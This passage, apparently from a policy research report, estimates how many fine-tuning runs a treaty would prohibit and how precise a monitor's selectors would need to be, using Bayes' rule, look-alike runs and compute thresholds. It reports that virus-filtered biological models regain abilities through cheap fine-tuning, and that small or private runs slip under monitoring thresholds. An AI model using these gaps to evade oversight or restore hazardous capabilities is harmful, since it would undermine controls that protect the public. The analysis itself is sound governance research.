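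Even among notices that name a particular model, most don't require fine-tuning. Cheung and Lau (2025), in *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems*, found dozens of procurement documents in six months that explicitly called for tools based on DeepSeek's models. They describe this as a relatively small number, on a platform that posts around 25,000 notices a day. McFaul and Bresnick, in *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*, give examples that range from translation and document generation to a command system for a cluster of unmanned vehicles. A supplier could provide the translation by installing DeepSeek as it is, and could build even the command system by writing ordinary software around an unmodified model.

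A few notices do point towards further training. IANS mentions one from October 2024 that called for Zhipu's GLM models to run on a military office network, where the military could adapt them for local use. *Artificial Eyes*, a study by the threat-intelligence company Recorded Future, says that the PLA and China's defence industry are probably prioritising models fine-tuned for intelligence tasks. So some of the notices involve fine-tuning, but nobody outside the PLA knows what share.

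### What papers, companies and products count

Research papers are better evidence that training took place. The Reuters review covered more than 80 Chinese papers and patents, many of which describe distillation, where developers train a small model on the outputs of a larger one. One PLA intelligence and cyber-warfare unit used GPT-3.5 to summarise sensitive source code, then trained a Chinese model on the summaries so that the model could run entirely inside military networks. But the number of papers is a poor guide to the number of runs, as it is for academic work in general, and a patent may describe a method that nobody has used. The papers also span several years.

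Ukraine counts the companies that have access to its data for training models. More than 100 can use the Brave1 Dataroom, and others can use Avengers Labs, a platform with 5 million annotated battlefield frames, according to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Ukrainian defense companies to train their own AI models*. Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine's new AI platform trains weapons on five million frames* reports that a system trained on this data already analyses more than 100,000 drone video streams a month and detects about 70% of enemy targets. The number of streams measures how much one finished system is used, not how many training runs it took. Britain signed an agreement in August 2026 that also allows it to train models on the Avengers data, and Janes (2026) reports that two projects with British companies have begun.

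FitzGerald and colleagues provide what seems to be the only public figure for how many runs went into a military product. They did more than 40 full fine-tuning runs for EdgeRunner 20B, varying the learning rate, batch size, number of passes through the data and format of the examples. This may be more than usual, since they wanted to publish what they learned about the settings. The figure also covers only one product, built on one base model, from a company that sells a range of products.

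### Biological models and virus data

Biological models learn from protein or DNA sequences much as language models learn from text. Some developers remove virus data before pre-training so that the published model is less useful for making a dangerous pathogen. Safety researchers have fine-tuned these models to test whether the protection lasts.

The developers of Evo 2, a DNA model, left viruses that infect humans, animals and plants out of its training data. In *Open-weight genome language model safeguards*, Black, Hanke and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned the model on sequences from 110 viruses that infect humans. This partly restored the missing abilities, according to a summary in GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape*. *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (2025) covers related research.

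Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) measured the effect more exactly in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* by training their own models. They used the design of ESM-2, a family of protein models, and trained versions with and without viral proteins. Removing the viral proteins made the models worse at tasks involving viruses and left their other abilities almost unchanged. Fine-tuning on the missing data then restored the lost performance. The most expensive case took 12 to 20 hours on one H100, which costs at most about $80. The researchers fine-tuned models of five sizes, so they must have done at least five runs.

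All of this is openly published defensive work, some of it by staff of the UK government's AI Security Institute. There seems to be no publicly documented case of anyone fine-tuning a model to make a biological or chemical weapon. This is only weak evidence that it hasn't happened, because anyone who did it would keep quiet and would need very little computation.

### A low and a high figure

No source counts runs, so they have to be estimated by multiplying the number of projects by the number of runs per project. The low estimate uses 5 runs per project, which is the more recent of the two Databricks ratios for ordinary machine learning. The high estimate uses EdgeRunner's figure of 40.

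For China, the low estimate starts with 2,857 contract awards in two years, or about 1,430 a year. If one in ten involves fine-tuning, that makes 143 projects and about 700 runs. The high estimate starts with about 4,500 requests for proposals a year and assumes that half lead to a project with fine-tuning. At 40 runs each, these 2,250 projects make 90,000 runs.

For Ukraine, the low estimate assumes that half of the 100 companies fine-tune one model a year, with five runs per model, which makes 250 runs a year. The high estimate assumes that every company fine-tunes five models a year, with 40 runs per model, which makes 20,000.

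Adding EdgeRunner's 40 runs to the low figures gives a low estimate of about 1,000 runs a year under a ban on any military use. For the high estimate, the Chinese and Ukrainian total of 110,000 is multiplied by a guessed factor of five, giving 550,000, to allow for classified work and for the United States, Russia, Israel and every other country with a serious military AI programme.

A targeting ban would cover all the Ukrainian runs and perhaps a fifth of the Chinese ones, though that fraction is another guess because nobody has counted requests by task. The same steps give a low figure of about 400 runs. The high figure is 190,000, which is the sum of 18,000 Chinese runs and 20,000 Ukrainian ones, multiplied by five.

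For biological and chemical weapons, the low figure is zero, if nobody is fine-tuning models for this purpose and the rule exempts safety research. The high figure is 1,000 runs, if ten secret programmes do 40 runs each and safety research adds another 600 with no exemption. Those 600 could come from 60 studies a year with ten runs each, many more than the handful publicly known.

| Rule | Low | High | Share of 10 million runs |
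|---|---|---|---|
| Any military use | 1,000 | 550,000 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 18 |
| Targeting and weapons control | 400 | 190,000 | 1 in 25,000 to 1 in 53 |
| Biological or chemical weapons | 0 | 1,000 | None to 1 in 10,000 |

For both military rules, the high figure is around 500 times the low one, which is too wide a range to support any precise claim about the base rate. The ranges do support the weaker claim that the choice of rule matters a lot, since a ban on any military use could prohibit hundreds of times as many runs as a ban on biological and chemical weapons.

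The two military estimates describe what people do now, while it is legal. An agreement that worked at all would stop much of it, because armies that now publish their requests for AI would presumably stop publishing requests for prohibited AI, and many would stop the work too. If 99% of the targeting runs ended, between 4 and 1,900 would remain. Those would also be the hardest to find, because the people doing them would be hiding them.

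The illustrative figure of 100 prohibited runs, or 1 in 100,000, is reasonable for a ban on biological and chemical weapons, or for a targeting ban that nearly everyone obeys. It would be much too low for a ban on military use that the world's armies ignored, but in that case a monitor would hardly need a selector, because it could start with the armies' suppliers.

### The lawful runs that look most like prohibited ones

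Most lawful runs have nothing to do with weapons. Airbnb told investigators that it runs customised Qwen models for customer support. The PLA wants models from the same family, but anyone who looked at Airbnb's training data could tell that its models weren't weapons. Other lawful runs resemble prohibited ones so closely that even an expert might need to ask what they are for.

Object detection for drones is the clearest example under a targeting ban. The developer collects images from the air, draws a box around each object of interest, and fine-tunes a model to draw such boxes on new images. Power companies can use this to find damaged insulators, rescue services to find people in the water, and both city planners and armies to count vehicles. An airport that wants to spot intruding drones needs much the same images as a Ukrainian company that builds interceptors.

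Satellite imagery raises the same difficulty. Probasco and colleagues found many Chinese requests for technology to detect American naval vessels. A coastguard looking for illegal fishing would also train a model to find ships whose crews are trying to avoid detection. The two models might differ only in which ships appear in the training images, and the coastguard has good reason to include warships so that the model doesn't misclassify them as trawlers.

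In biology, ordinary research can look more suspicious than dangerous research. *Self Distillation Fine-Tuning of Protein Language Models Improves Versatility in Protein Design* (2025) describes fine-tuning a model called GenSLM on 30,000 gene sequences for one enzyme. GenSLM's developers had already fine-tuned it on 1.5 million genomes of the virus that causes COVID-19, to learn how the virus evolves. A selector based on the amount of data from a human virus would rank that COVID-19 run far above the run with 110 viruses, which deliberately restored abilities that Evo 2's developers had tried to leave out. Work on viral genomes is common enough to have its own benchmarks for DNA models, such as *ViroBench* (2026).

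Toxicity prediction is the chemical counterpart. Drug developers train models to recognise poisonous molecules so that they can discard them early. Someone looking for a poison needs the same model but would keep those molecules. In reinforcement fine-tuning, the two users' runs could differ only in whether the grader penalises or rewards toxicity.

Vulnerability research matters mainly if a ban covers any military use or counts cyber weapons as weapons. Security companies fine-tune models to find flaws in software and to test whether an intruder could exploit them. One of the PLA notices in the congressional report called for a model to support "intelligent attack" and "intelligent penetration" on a training range, which is very similar to what a bank wants when it hires people to test its defences.

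The last group is defensive and non-combat military work, and its size depends on what the rule bans. EdgeRunner would be prohibited under a ban on any military use, but under a ban on targeting it would be a lawful model trained on infantry doctrine. Replacing the first ban with the second would therefore move runs out of the prohibited group and into the group that a selector is most likely to confuse with it. Based on the estimates above, between 600 and 360,000 runs a year would move.

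### How many look-alikes there are

Nobody has counted these runs either, but for biology and chemistry we can start from the number of scientific models on Hugging Face. It gained 14,800 in 2026 up to 20 November, which is equivalent to about 16,700 in a full year, or about 83,000 runs at 5 runs per model. Published models account for 2.5 million of the 11 million runs in the central estimate of the world total, so scaling up in the same proportion gives about 370,000 scientific runs. If half of them concern proteins, genomes or molecules, a crude selector for biological and chemical weapons could flag roughly 180,000 runs a year. A better selector might wrongly flag only runs that involve viruses or toxicity, which would be about 18,000 if they are a tenth of that group.

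The estimate for drones and satellites is an assumption that 1% of all runs train a model to find objects in aerial or satellite images, which makes 100,000 runs in the illustrative case. Vulnerability research might add another 20,000 under a ban on any military use. A researcher could improve on these guesses with fairly little work. Many models on Hugging Face have a tag for their task, such as object detection, so the researcher could count the tagged models and read a few hundred of their descriptions to see how many use aerial or satellite images. A catalogue of biological AI tools would allow a similar check on the estimate of 180,000. Neither method would cover private runs, which include most of the military work.

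A round figure of 100,000 look-alikes, or 1% of the illustrative total, is therefore a defensible estimate under any of the three rules. The true number could easily be ten times smaller or several times larger.

### Why the look-alikes matter more than the average run

A selector that ignores purpose, such as one that flags every run above a certain size, is not especially likely to flag look-alikes. If look-alikes are 1% of lawful runs and similar in size to the rest, they will be about 1% of the false alarms.

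With a selector that responds to purpose, the false alarms are distributed very differently. Let H be the number of look-alikes and N the number of all lawful runs. If the selector flags a share *h* of the look-alikes and a share *e* of the other lawful runs, then

false flags = H × *h* + (N − H) × *e*

Suppose the selector in the illustrative case flags 20% of the 100,000 look-alikes and 1 in 10,000 of the other 9.9 million lawful runs. The look-alikes would produce 20,000 false flags and the other runs 990, so 1% of the runs would cause about 95% of the false alarms. Halving the error rate on look-alikes would remove 10,000 false flags, about ten times as many as eliminating every error on the other runs, such as customer-support bots and document summarisers.

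The 20% is only an assumption, but the conclusion doesn't depend on it much. Look-alikes cause more than half of the false flags whenever the selector is more than 99 times as likely to flag a look-alike as another lawful run. A selector that can recognise a targeting model at all will probably exceed that ratio, because it has to respond to features such as aerial images of vehicles, which look-alikes have and customer-support bots don't. Making the selector sensitive enough to catch more prohibited runs will usually make it flag more look-alikes too.

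This also affects how to test a selector. The one in this example has a low overall false-positive rate, about 0.2%, but look-alikes produce nearly all of its false alarms. A random sample of 1,000 lawful runs would contain only about ten look-alikes, and the selector would flag about two of them. A developer who saw two false flags, or by chance none, would learn almost nothing about how the selector handles look-alikes. A useful test would need several hundred look-alikes, deliberately chosen from drone companies, drug developers, virus laboratories and defence contractors. These organisations have some of the strongest reasons to refuse to share their training data.

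## Working out how many flags would be false

A selector that sounds accurate can produce almost nothing but false alarms. In the illustrative case, 100 of the 10 million runs a year are prohibited. A selector with a 90% detection rate and a 1% false-positive rate would flag 90 of them, along with 99,999 of the 9,999,900 lawful runs. Reviewers would therefore receive about 100,000 flags, of which about one in 1,100 would be true, a precision of 0.09%.

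### Bayes' rule and the odds form

Dividing each of these counts by the total number of runs gives a formula:

precision = πd / (πd + (1 − π)f)

Here π is the base rate, d the detection rate and f the false-positive rate. The numerator is the share of all runs that are both prohibited and flagged, and the denominator is the share of all runs that the selector flags. The formula is Bayes' rule, which converts the probability that a prohibited run is flagged (90%) into the probability that a flagged run is prohibited (0.09%). People who ignore the base rate tend to assume that these two probabilities are similar, which is known as the base-rate fallacy.

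The same rule is easier to use with odds:

odds after a flag = odds before the flag × d / f

The likelihood ratio, d / f, is 0.9 / 0.01, or 90 in the illustrative case. Before a flag, the odds that a run is prohibited are 1 to 99,999. The flag multiplies those odds by 90, which makes them about 1 to 1,111. A likelihood ratio of 90 is strong evidence by most standards. If half of all runs were prohibited, one flag would make a run 99% likely to be prohibited. In the illustrative case, it only raises the probability from 1 in 100,000 to about 1 in 1,100.

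For one flag in ten to be true, the odds that a flag is true must be 1 to 9, which requires a likelihood ratio of about 11,000. With 90 true flags, there can be at most 810 false ones among the 9,999,900 lawful runs, a false-positive rate of about 8 in 100,000. This is more than 120 times lower than 1%. A better detection rate can't make up the difference, because even perfect detection would raise the original likelihood ratio only from 90 to 100.

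Look-alikes make the target even harder to meet. If there are 100,000 of them, as estimated above, keeping to 810 false flags would mean flagging at most 0.8% of them, even if the selector flagged no other lawful runs.

### Whether the base rate or the false-positive rate matters more

The table keeps the detection rate at 90% and the total at 10 million runs, and varies the other two rates tenfold in each direction. Each cell gives the number of flags per true flag.

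| Prohibited runs (base rate) | 0.1% false positives | 1% false positives | 10% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 (1 in 1,000,000) | 1,100 | 11,000 | 110,000 |
| 100 (1 in 100,000) | 110 | 1,100 | 11,000 |
| 1,000 (1 in 10,000) | 12 | 110 | 1,100 |
| False flags a year, in every row | 10,000 | 100,000 | 1,000,000 |

The base rate and the false-positive rate affect precision about equally. When nearly all flags are false, precision is close to πd / f, so making prohibited runs ten times as common has the same effect as making false positives ten times as rare. The amount of work depends far more on the false-positive rate than on the base rate, because the false-positive rate almost entirely determines the number of false flags.

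The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) concluded that the base rate affects the number of false positives per true positive far more than anything else does. This makes sense for the polygraph, because investigators use it both on suspects who are as likely as not to be guilty and on employees of whom fewer than one in a thousand is a spy. The base rate for fine-tuning is also very uncertain (the low and high estimates for military runs were about 500 times apart), so it would be a mistake to quote a single precision for any selector.

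A regime's designer has little control over the base rate, except by changing what the agreement prohibits or which runs are monitored. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026), on defences against deepfake deception, suggests checking only at high-value decision points, where attacks make up a larger share of the cases checked. A monitor could likewise check only the 100,000 look-alikes and the 100 prohibited runs. A selector with 90% detection and 1% false positives would then raise about 1,000 false flags, and about one flag in 12 would be true. But the monitor would first need a way to find those 100,100 runs, which is most of the difficulty, and the selector would have to keep its 1% false-positive rate on the hardest cases.

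### Proving that the false-positive rate is low enough

Suppose a developer says that a selector wrongly flags only 8 lawful runs in 100,000. The obvious test is to try it on a large number of lawful runs and see whether it raises any false alarms. If the true false-positive rate is p, the probability of no false alarm in n independent lawful runs is (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for n gives roughly

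n = 3 / p

This is the rule of three. If n trials produce no event, we can be 95% confident that the event's true rate is below 3/n. For a rate of 8.1 in 100,000, n is about 37,000.

Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, used the rule to warn surgeons against reading too much into an absence of complications. In the published series of keyhole operations they examined, no patient had lost a limb or died from a major injury to a blood vessel. Depending on the series, the true risk could still have been as high as 4 in 1,000 or 12 in 100.

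A selector that only just meets the target would probably fail this test, because it would raise three false alarms on average in 37,000 runs and has only a 5% chance of raising none. A selector with a true rate of 1 in 100,000 would pass about 69% of the time. After a single false alarm, the developer could still show with the same confidence that the selector meets the target, but would need about 59,000 lawful runs in total, with no further alarms.

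The 37,000 runs also have to be independent and typical of those the selector will be used on. A sweep of 140 runs on the same few datasets provides much less evidence than 140 unrelated runs, because a selector that responds to the data will tend to flag all of them or none. Existing tests are far smaller. *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents* (Egler, Schulman and Carlini, 2025) reports a 1% false-positive rate from 100 audits of only five benign models. The sample also needs to include look-alikes as often as they occur in practice, which would be about 370 of them.

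The low base rate makes one part of the test easier. A random sample of 37,000 runs would contain a prohibited run only about a third of the time, so the developer would only need to investigate the runs the selector flagged, not establish that every run was lawful. A large cloud provider could probably test a selector that uses billing or power records entirely on its existing logs, but testing one that reads training data would require permission to process 37,000 customers' files.

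*The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* argues that a cautious upper bound, like the one from the rule of three, can backfire when people use it in later calculations, and that it is better to be candid about everything they know. If a selector raises no false alarms in 300 runs, the upper bound on its false-alarm rate is 1%, but 100,000 false flags a year would be close to the worst case consistent with the test, not a forecast. Experience with similar selectors could give good reason to think the true number is far smaller. The paper's advice is sound for a single organisation making its own plans. It is less helpful for a treaty between rivals, who can both count alarms but may disagree about what the earlier experience shows.

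### Why precision on a test set does not carry over

Developers usually test a detector on a set in which the target cases are common, because they need enough of them to measure the detection rate. With 1,000 prohibited and 1,000 lawful runs, the selector in the illustrative case would give 900 true flags and 10 false ones, a precision of 99%. Its precision in the field would be 0.09%. The 99% is calculated correctly, but it applies only when half of all runs are prohibited.

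The National Research Council made this comparison for a lie detector that catches half of all deceptive people. Among criminal suspects, half of them guilty, 81% of those who fail the test would be deceptive. If the test were given to employees, of whom one in 1,000 is deceptive, only 0.4% of those who fail would be deceptive.

Research on AI security has the same weakness. Abbasi, Núñez V. and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, examined eleven evaluations of detectors that look for AI agents following an attacker's planted instructions. Attacks or anomalies made up between 16% and 86% of the test samples, and none of the evaluations varied that share. The researchers also tested their own detectors. One had an 88% chance of scoring a random attacked session above a random harmless one, but when 2% of sessions were attacks, only 7.6%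 of its alerts were true, or about 12 false alerts for each true one. That implies a likelihood ratio of about 4. In the illustrative case, if a selector had the same ratio, about one in 25,000 flags would be true.

Detection and false-positive rates carry over to new settings better than precision does because they don't depend on the base rate, but they do depend on which lawful cases are in the test. Abbasi and colleagues moved the same detector's precision between 3.9% and 11.7% by changing only the share of harmless sessions that resembled attacks. None of the detectors they trained on one benchmark did better than chance on another, though one of these types was nearly perfect when they trained and tested it on the second benchmark. Predicting a selector's performance in the field therefore requires knowing both the base rate and the mix of lawful runs there.

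### Combining two selectors

A monitor could try to reach the target by flagging a run only when two selectors both pick it. Suppose each selector catches 90% of prohibited runs and wrongly picks 1% of lawful ones, and their errors are independent. Their likelihood ratios then multiply, from 90 for one selector to 8,100 for both. Together they catch 81 of the 100 prohibited runs and wrongly flag only about 1,000 lawful ones, so about one flag in 13 is true.

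This only works if the selectors err on different runs. Noumi, Nowshin and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Security*, derive the same multiplication for checks on automated security test results, and find that two checks are no better than one when their errors are strongly correlated. The next table shows how quickly the gain shrinks, assuming that the selectors together still catch 81 prohibited runs.

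| Share of one selector's false flags that the other repeats | False flags left | Flags for each true one |
|---|---|---|
| 1% (independent errors) | 1,000 | 13 |
| 10% | 10,000 | 120 |
| 50% | 50,000 | 620 |
| 100% | 100,000 | 1,200 |

If the second selector repeats just 10% of the first one's false flags, the pair loses nine-tenths of its benefit, even though that is a correlation of only about 0.09. In the last row, the pair does slightly worse than a single selector because requiring agreement misses some prohibited runs and removes no false alarms.

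Medical researchers have measured how often such repeats happen. *A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests performed in sequence* (Fanshawe, Nicholson and colleagues, 2024) includes data on patients who took the same stool test for bowel cancer twice. Among 1,299 people without cancer, 129 had a false positive on the first test, and 63 of those had another on the second. If the errors had been independent, only about 11 people would have had two false positives. Repeating an identical test is an extreme case, but it is not so different from buying two selectors that both look for aerial images of vehicles.

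Look-alikes would cause two selectors to make the same errors even if the selectors had nothing else in common. The earlier example was a selector that flags 20% of look-alikes and 1 in 10,000 other lawful runs, for a total of about 21,000 false flags. Suppose a second selector has the same rates, and the two selectors' errors are independent within each group. Someone who knew only the overall false-positive rate, about 0.2%, would square it and expect both selectors to flag 44 lawful runs. The real number would be about 4,000, because most of each selector's errors fall on the same 1% of runs. Testing each selector separately wouldn't reveal this. *Aggregating multiple test results to improve medical decision-making* notes that manufacturers of medical tests don't usually report how their products' results depend on one another, and there is no reason to expect more from companies selling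 selectors.

Using two different AI models as selectors might not help much either. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. More accurate models had more highly correlated errors, even when different companies had built them. The 60% figure doesn't apply directly to yes-or-no judgements about fine-tuning runs, but it suggests that a second model will often make the same mistakes as the first. It would be better to pair selectors that use different kinds of evidence, such as one that uses customer records and one that uses the contents of a training file.

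Other ways of combining signals increase the number of false alarms. If the monitor flags a run when either selector picks it, detection rises to 99% but false flags nearly double to 199,000. A rule such as "at least three of these ten warning signs" is also much looser than it sounds. If a lawful run has a 5% chance of showing each sign, independently, its chance of showing all ten is about 1 in 10 trillion, but its chance of showing at least three is 1.15%, which would mean 115,000 false flags. In an example from *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure* (2025), relaxing an exact match to a threshold rule raises the probability of a false match for one person from about 10^−35 to 10^−4.

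Even a trained combination of detectors can perform worse than one of the detectors in it. *Fusion Under Component Failure* (2026) compares a single detector of AI-generated images with an ensemble of several. If 1% of images were synthetic, 57% of the single detector's flags would be correct, compared with 13% of the ensemble's, because the ensemble's false-positive rate is 9.4 times as high.

### Axelsson's argument, and the case for imprecise flags

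The classic statement of the problem comes from computer security. In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), Stefan Axelsson considered a small installation that produces a million log records a day. He assumed two intrusions a day, each affecting ten records, so the base rate is 2 in 100,000, only twice the rate in the illustrative case.

Axelsson showed that even a system that detects every intrusion would need a false-alarm rate of about 1 in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be true. If detection fell to 70%, the share of true alarms would fall only to 58%. If instead the false-alarm rate rose to 1 in 1,000, it would fall to about 2%. He concluded that how well such a system suppresses false alarms, rather than how well it recognises intrusions, limits its effectiveness.

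Axelsson's argument also depends on how people respond to alarms. The installation has one security officer, who probably has other duties. He took studies of operators in power stations, paper mills and ships to suggest that most people would stop trusting a system well before half of its alarms were false. They would then ignore the true alarms too, even if they had time to check every alarm.

Axelsson compared his requirement with published tests and found that several systems had false-alarm rates between ten and a thousand times too high, while a few came close to meeting it. He acknowledged that he had assumed the base rate and that nobody had run experiments on how security officers respond to false alarms. He also thought that proving detectors could never meet the standard would take as much work as proving they could.

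The best reply is that a flag can be used to select runs for a further check rather than as a verdict. If that check takes little effort, a precision of 1 in 1,100 may be acceptable. AI companies already have reasons to work this way. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) reviews research on misuse monitoring in which a detector that uses very little compute discards most harmless material, and a model that uses more compute examines only the rest. This combination achieves most of the model's performance with little more compute than the detector uses alone.

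*Escalate or Close* (2026), a study of screening web traffic for attacks, gives a rule for when the further check costs more in total than the selector. If the selector passes on 1% of harmless cases, this happens once the further check costs more than 100 times as much per case as the selector. If the selector passes on 0.1%, the threshold is 1,000 times. An automated check of some billing records might stay below the threshold, but a day of an expert's time certainly would not.

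The further check also has to be accurate, because the odds after the selector's flag are only 1 to 1,111. Bringing them to 1 to 9 takes a likelihood ratio of about 120. If the check detects 90% of unlawful runs, it can wrongly confirm no more than 0.7% of the lawful runs it sees, and the selector has already picked those runs for their resemblance to unlawful ones. By the rule of three, showing that the check meets this limit would take about 410 lawful flagged runs with no false confirmation. That is far fewer to examine closely than 37,000, though the selector would have to process about 41,000 lawful runs to supply them.

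Some fields, such as polygraph screening, have no such check. The National Research Council calculated that a polygraph more accurate than any real one, set to catch 8 of 10 spies among 10,000 employees, would also implicate 1,598 loyal employees. A stricter setting would implicate only 39 loyal employees but miss 8 of the 10 spies. By contrast, doctors can use imperfect screening tests because they often have a more accurate test for people who screen positive. Fine-tuning is easier to check than spying because the training data, the grader and the model usually exist somewhere and an inspector could in principle examine them, though whether a monitor would be allowed to is a legal and political question.

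Jensen, Rattigan and Blau (2003), in *Information Awareness*, gave a more ambitious reply to critics of an American programme for finding terrorists in databases. The critics had assumed that the system would judge each person once, in isolation. Jensen and colleagues simulated a system that first ranked everyone using fairly innocuous data, then collected information about relationships only for the top 2% and the people linked to them. It reached moderately high accuracy while opening the complete records of about 10% of the population.

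This could help with fine-tuning, because runs also come in groups. A monitor would have more evidence about a weapons developer that does 40 runs than about one that does a single run. However, 2% of the groups in the simulation were terrorist cells, so we can infer little from it about a base rate of 1 in 100,000. Jensen and colleagues also acknowledged that their method would hardly help against people acting alone, that it could wrongly implicate whole groups at once, and that suspects might avoid creating the links it relied on. A single secret run on a private machine would defeat the method in the same ways a lone terrorist would.

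### What "manageable" could mean

The acceptable precision depends on the cost of an intervention and the harm it prevents, according to *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes*. If each check costs $1,000, a precision of 1 in 1,100 means spending about $1.1 million for each prohibited run found. That would be a low price for stopping a biological weapon, but far too much for stopping an army from fine-tuning a model to sort its medical records.

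The simplest measure is reviewer hours. At three minutes each, reviewing the 100,000 flags in the illustrative case would take 5,000 hours a year, or about three full-time staff. At a day each, it would take 800,000 hours and about 470 staff, many of whom would need to understand drones, virology or chemistry. If one flag in ten were true, there would be only 900 flags a year, and four or five people could review them all at a day each.

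Lawful users would care more about delay. An organisation that does 100 runs a year, each with an independent 1% chance of a false flag, has a 63% chance of getting at least one. If reviewers only look at flagged runs afterwards, most users might never notice. If a flagged run can't start until a reviewer clears it, a twenty-minute job could take days, and an AI agent trying one setting after another overnight would stop at the first flag. Some users would also face far more delays than others. A drone company might have most of its runs held up, while a firm that fine-tunes customer-support bots has none held up.

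Confidentiality sets a stricter limit than reviewers' time, because even an instant review can expose a trade secret. If reviewers opened the training data behind every flag, they would see data from about 1,100 lawful runs for each prohibited one. Many of those lawful runs would belong to drug developers and defence contractors. The National Research Council worried that false positives would drive good people away from security jobs. False alarms could similarly drive companies from hosted services to their own hardware, where they are harder to monitor.

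Under an international agreement, the tightest limit may be diplomatic. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) notes that Soviet objections to on-site inspections delayed arms control during the Cold War, and that the agreements of the early 1970s relied on satellites and other remote methods instead. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets a member demand a "challenge inspection" of another, but Baker and colleagues note that none has taken place. If reviewers could clear 99.9% of the false flags in the illustrative case without contacting a foreign government, about 100 lawful runs a year would still lead one state to ask another for an explanation or an inspection.

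## Selecting runs by size, hardware and power draw

For one flag in ten to be correct in the illustrative case (10 million runs a year, 100 of them prohibited), a selector needs a likelihood ratio of about 11,000. The least intrusive signals to select on are technical: how much computation a run takes, how many chips it uses and of what type, how long it lasts, what kind of work the chips appear to be doing, and which base model the run starts from. A monitor could collect most of these without opening a customer's files. But a run's purpose shows mainly in its training data and objective, which most of these signals don't measure.

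### Compute thresholds

Laws and draft treaties mostly select training runs by the number of arithmetic operations they take. Regulators have to rely on developers for this number. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, none of the EU, the United States and the UK has an independent technical way to check it. Cloud providers can estimate it from billing records. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) derives an upper limit on how much undeclared computation is possible at a given power reading.

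Even a developer's own estimate can be rough. *Thomson* (2026) describes a family of models that were made by training existing models further, and estimates the largest at 4.6 × 10^23 operations. That estimate would have been less than half as large if the developers had assumed that their chips ran at a uniform 30% of peak speed.

A twofold error hardly matters for ordinary fine-tuning, which is thousands of times too small to reach most thresholds. The table shows how many runs like those in the earlier examples it would take to reach each threshold. The small run trains an 8-billion-parameter model for 20 minutes on one H100, and the larger one trains a 70-billion-parameter model for 29 chip-hours.

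| Rule | Threshold (operations) | Small runs to reach it | Larger runs to reach it |
|---|---|---|---|
| US executive order, reporting (revoked) | 10^26 | 210 million | 2.4 million |
| EU AI Act, presumption of systemic risk | 10^25 | 21 million | 240,000 |
| Draft treaty, ban on training | 10^24 | 2.1 million | 24,000 |
| Draft treaty, ban on post-training | 10^23 | 210,000 | 2,400 |
| Draft treaty, approval and monitoring | 10^22 | 21,000 | 240 |

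The first two thresholds are in the list of existing rules in *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026). The other three come from *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a full draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit.

The draft explicitly counts fine-tuning as training, but Scher and colleagues want to prevent superintelligence, so they deliberately leave small runs alone. A run below 10^22 operations needs no approval, and nobody monitors it. They estimate that 16 H100s would take about a week to reach that threshold, assuming the chips run at full speed (at 40% of peak, it would take 18 days). Above the threshold, a developer must report all the training code and data and wait for written approval from American and Chinese inspectors. The inspectors therefore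 use the threshold only to select runs, which they then judge by their content.

The known military and biological fine-tunes would fall well below this threshold. EdgeRunner 20B, the American military model, had 1.6 million training records. If they averaged 500 tokens, one pass through them took at most 10^20 operations, a hundredth of the amount that would trigger monitoring. The longest virus-protein run, 20 hours on one H100, took about 3 × 10^19. The largest Thomson model would be at nearly five times the threshold above which the draft bans post-training. The draft allows for exceptions, but if its thresholds were used to find models adapted for weapons, they would select the lawful Thomson model and miss EdgeRunner.

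*International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) reports that other treaty proposals mostly set lower thresholds than existing laws do. It also reports disagreement about whether to count computation after pre-training. No fine-tune can reach the threshold if only pre-training counts. But if the fine-tuner's computation is added to the base model's total, even a tiny run can exceed it. DeepSeek-V3 took about 3 × 10^24 operations to train, so a threshold of 10^24 would then select every fine-tune of it, regardless of size.

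To catch ordinary fine-tuning by size, a regulator would have to lower the threshold to roughly 10^17 operations, 1/100,000 of the draft's lowest threshold. Suppose 90% of both prohibited and lawful fine-tuning runs are larger than that. In the illustrative case, the threshold would flag 90 prohibited runs and about 9 million lawful ones. One flag in 100,000 would identify a prohibited run, which is no better than picking runs at random.

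No choice of threshold avoids this, because the detection rate can't exceed 100%. If a selector flags a share *f* of lawful runs, then

likelihood ratio ≤ 1 / *f*

A threshold that half of lawful runs exceed therefore has a likelihood ratio of at most 2. A ratio of 11,000 would require a threshold that most prohibited runs exceed but fewer than one in 11,000 lawful runs do. The known cases give no reason to expect that such a threshold exists.

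Monitors also can't detect a change of objective from a run's size. *A Six-Dimensional Taxonomy of Post-Training Adaptation Techniques with Applications in AI Governance* (2026) treats such a change as highly consequential for regulation, but separates it from modifications that could make a compute threshold relevant. For example, a drug developer could use exactly as many operations to penalise toxic molecules as a poisoner would use to reward them.

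### Chips and hours

Rules based on hardware leave out small runs for much the same reason. The revoked American order applied to clusters capable of more than 10^20 operations a second, or about 100,000 H100s at peak speed. The draft treaty is far stricter, requiring monitoring of any cluster larger than 16 H100s. But a cluster of exactly 16 H100s would be exempt from that requirement, and it could complete about 420,000 twenty-minute runs in a year.

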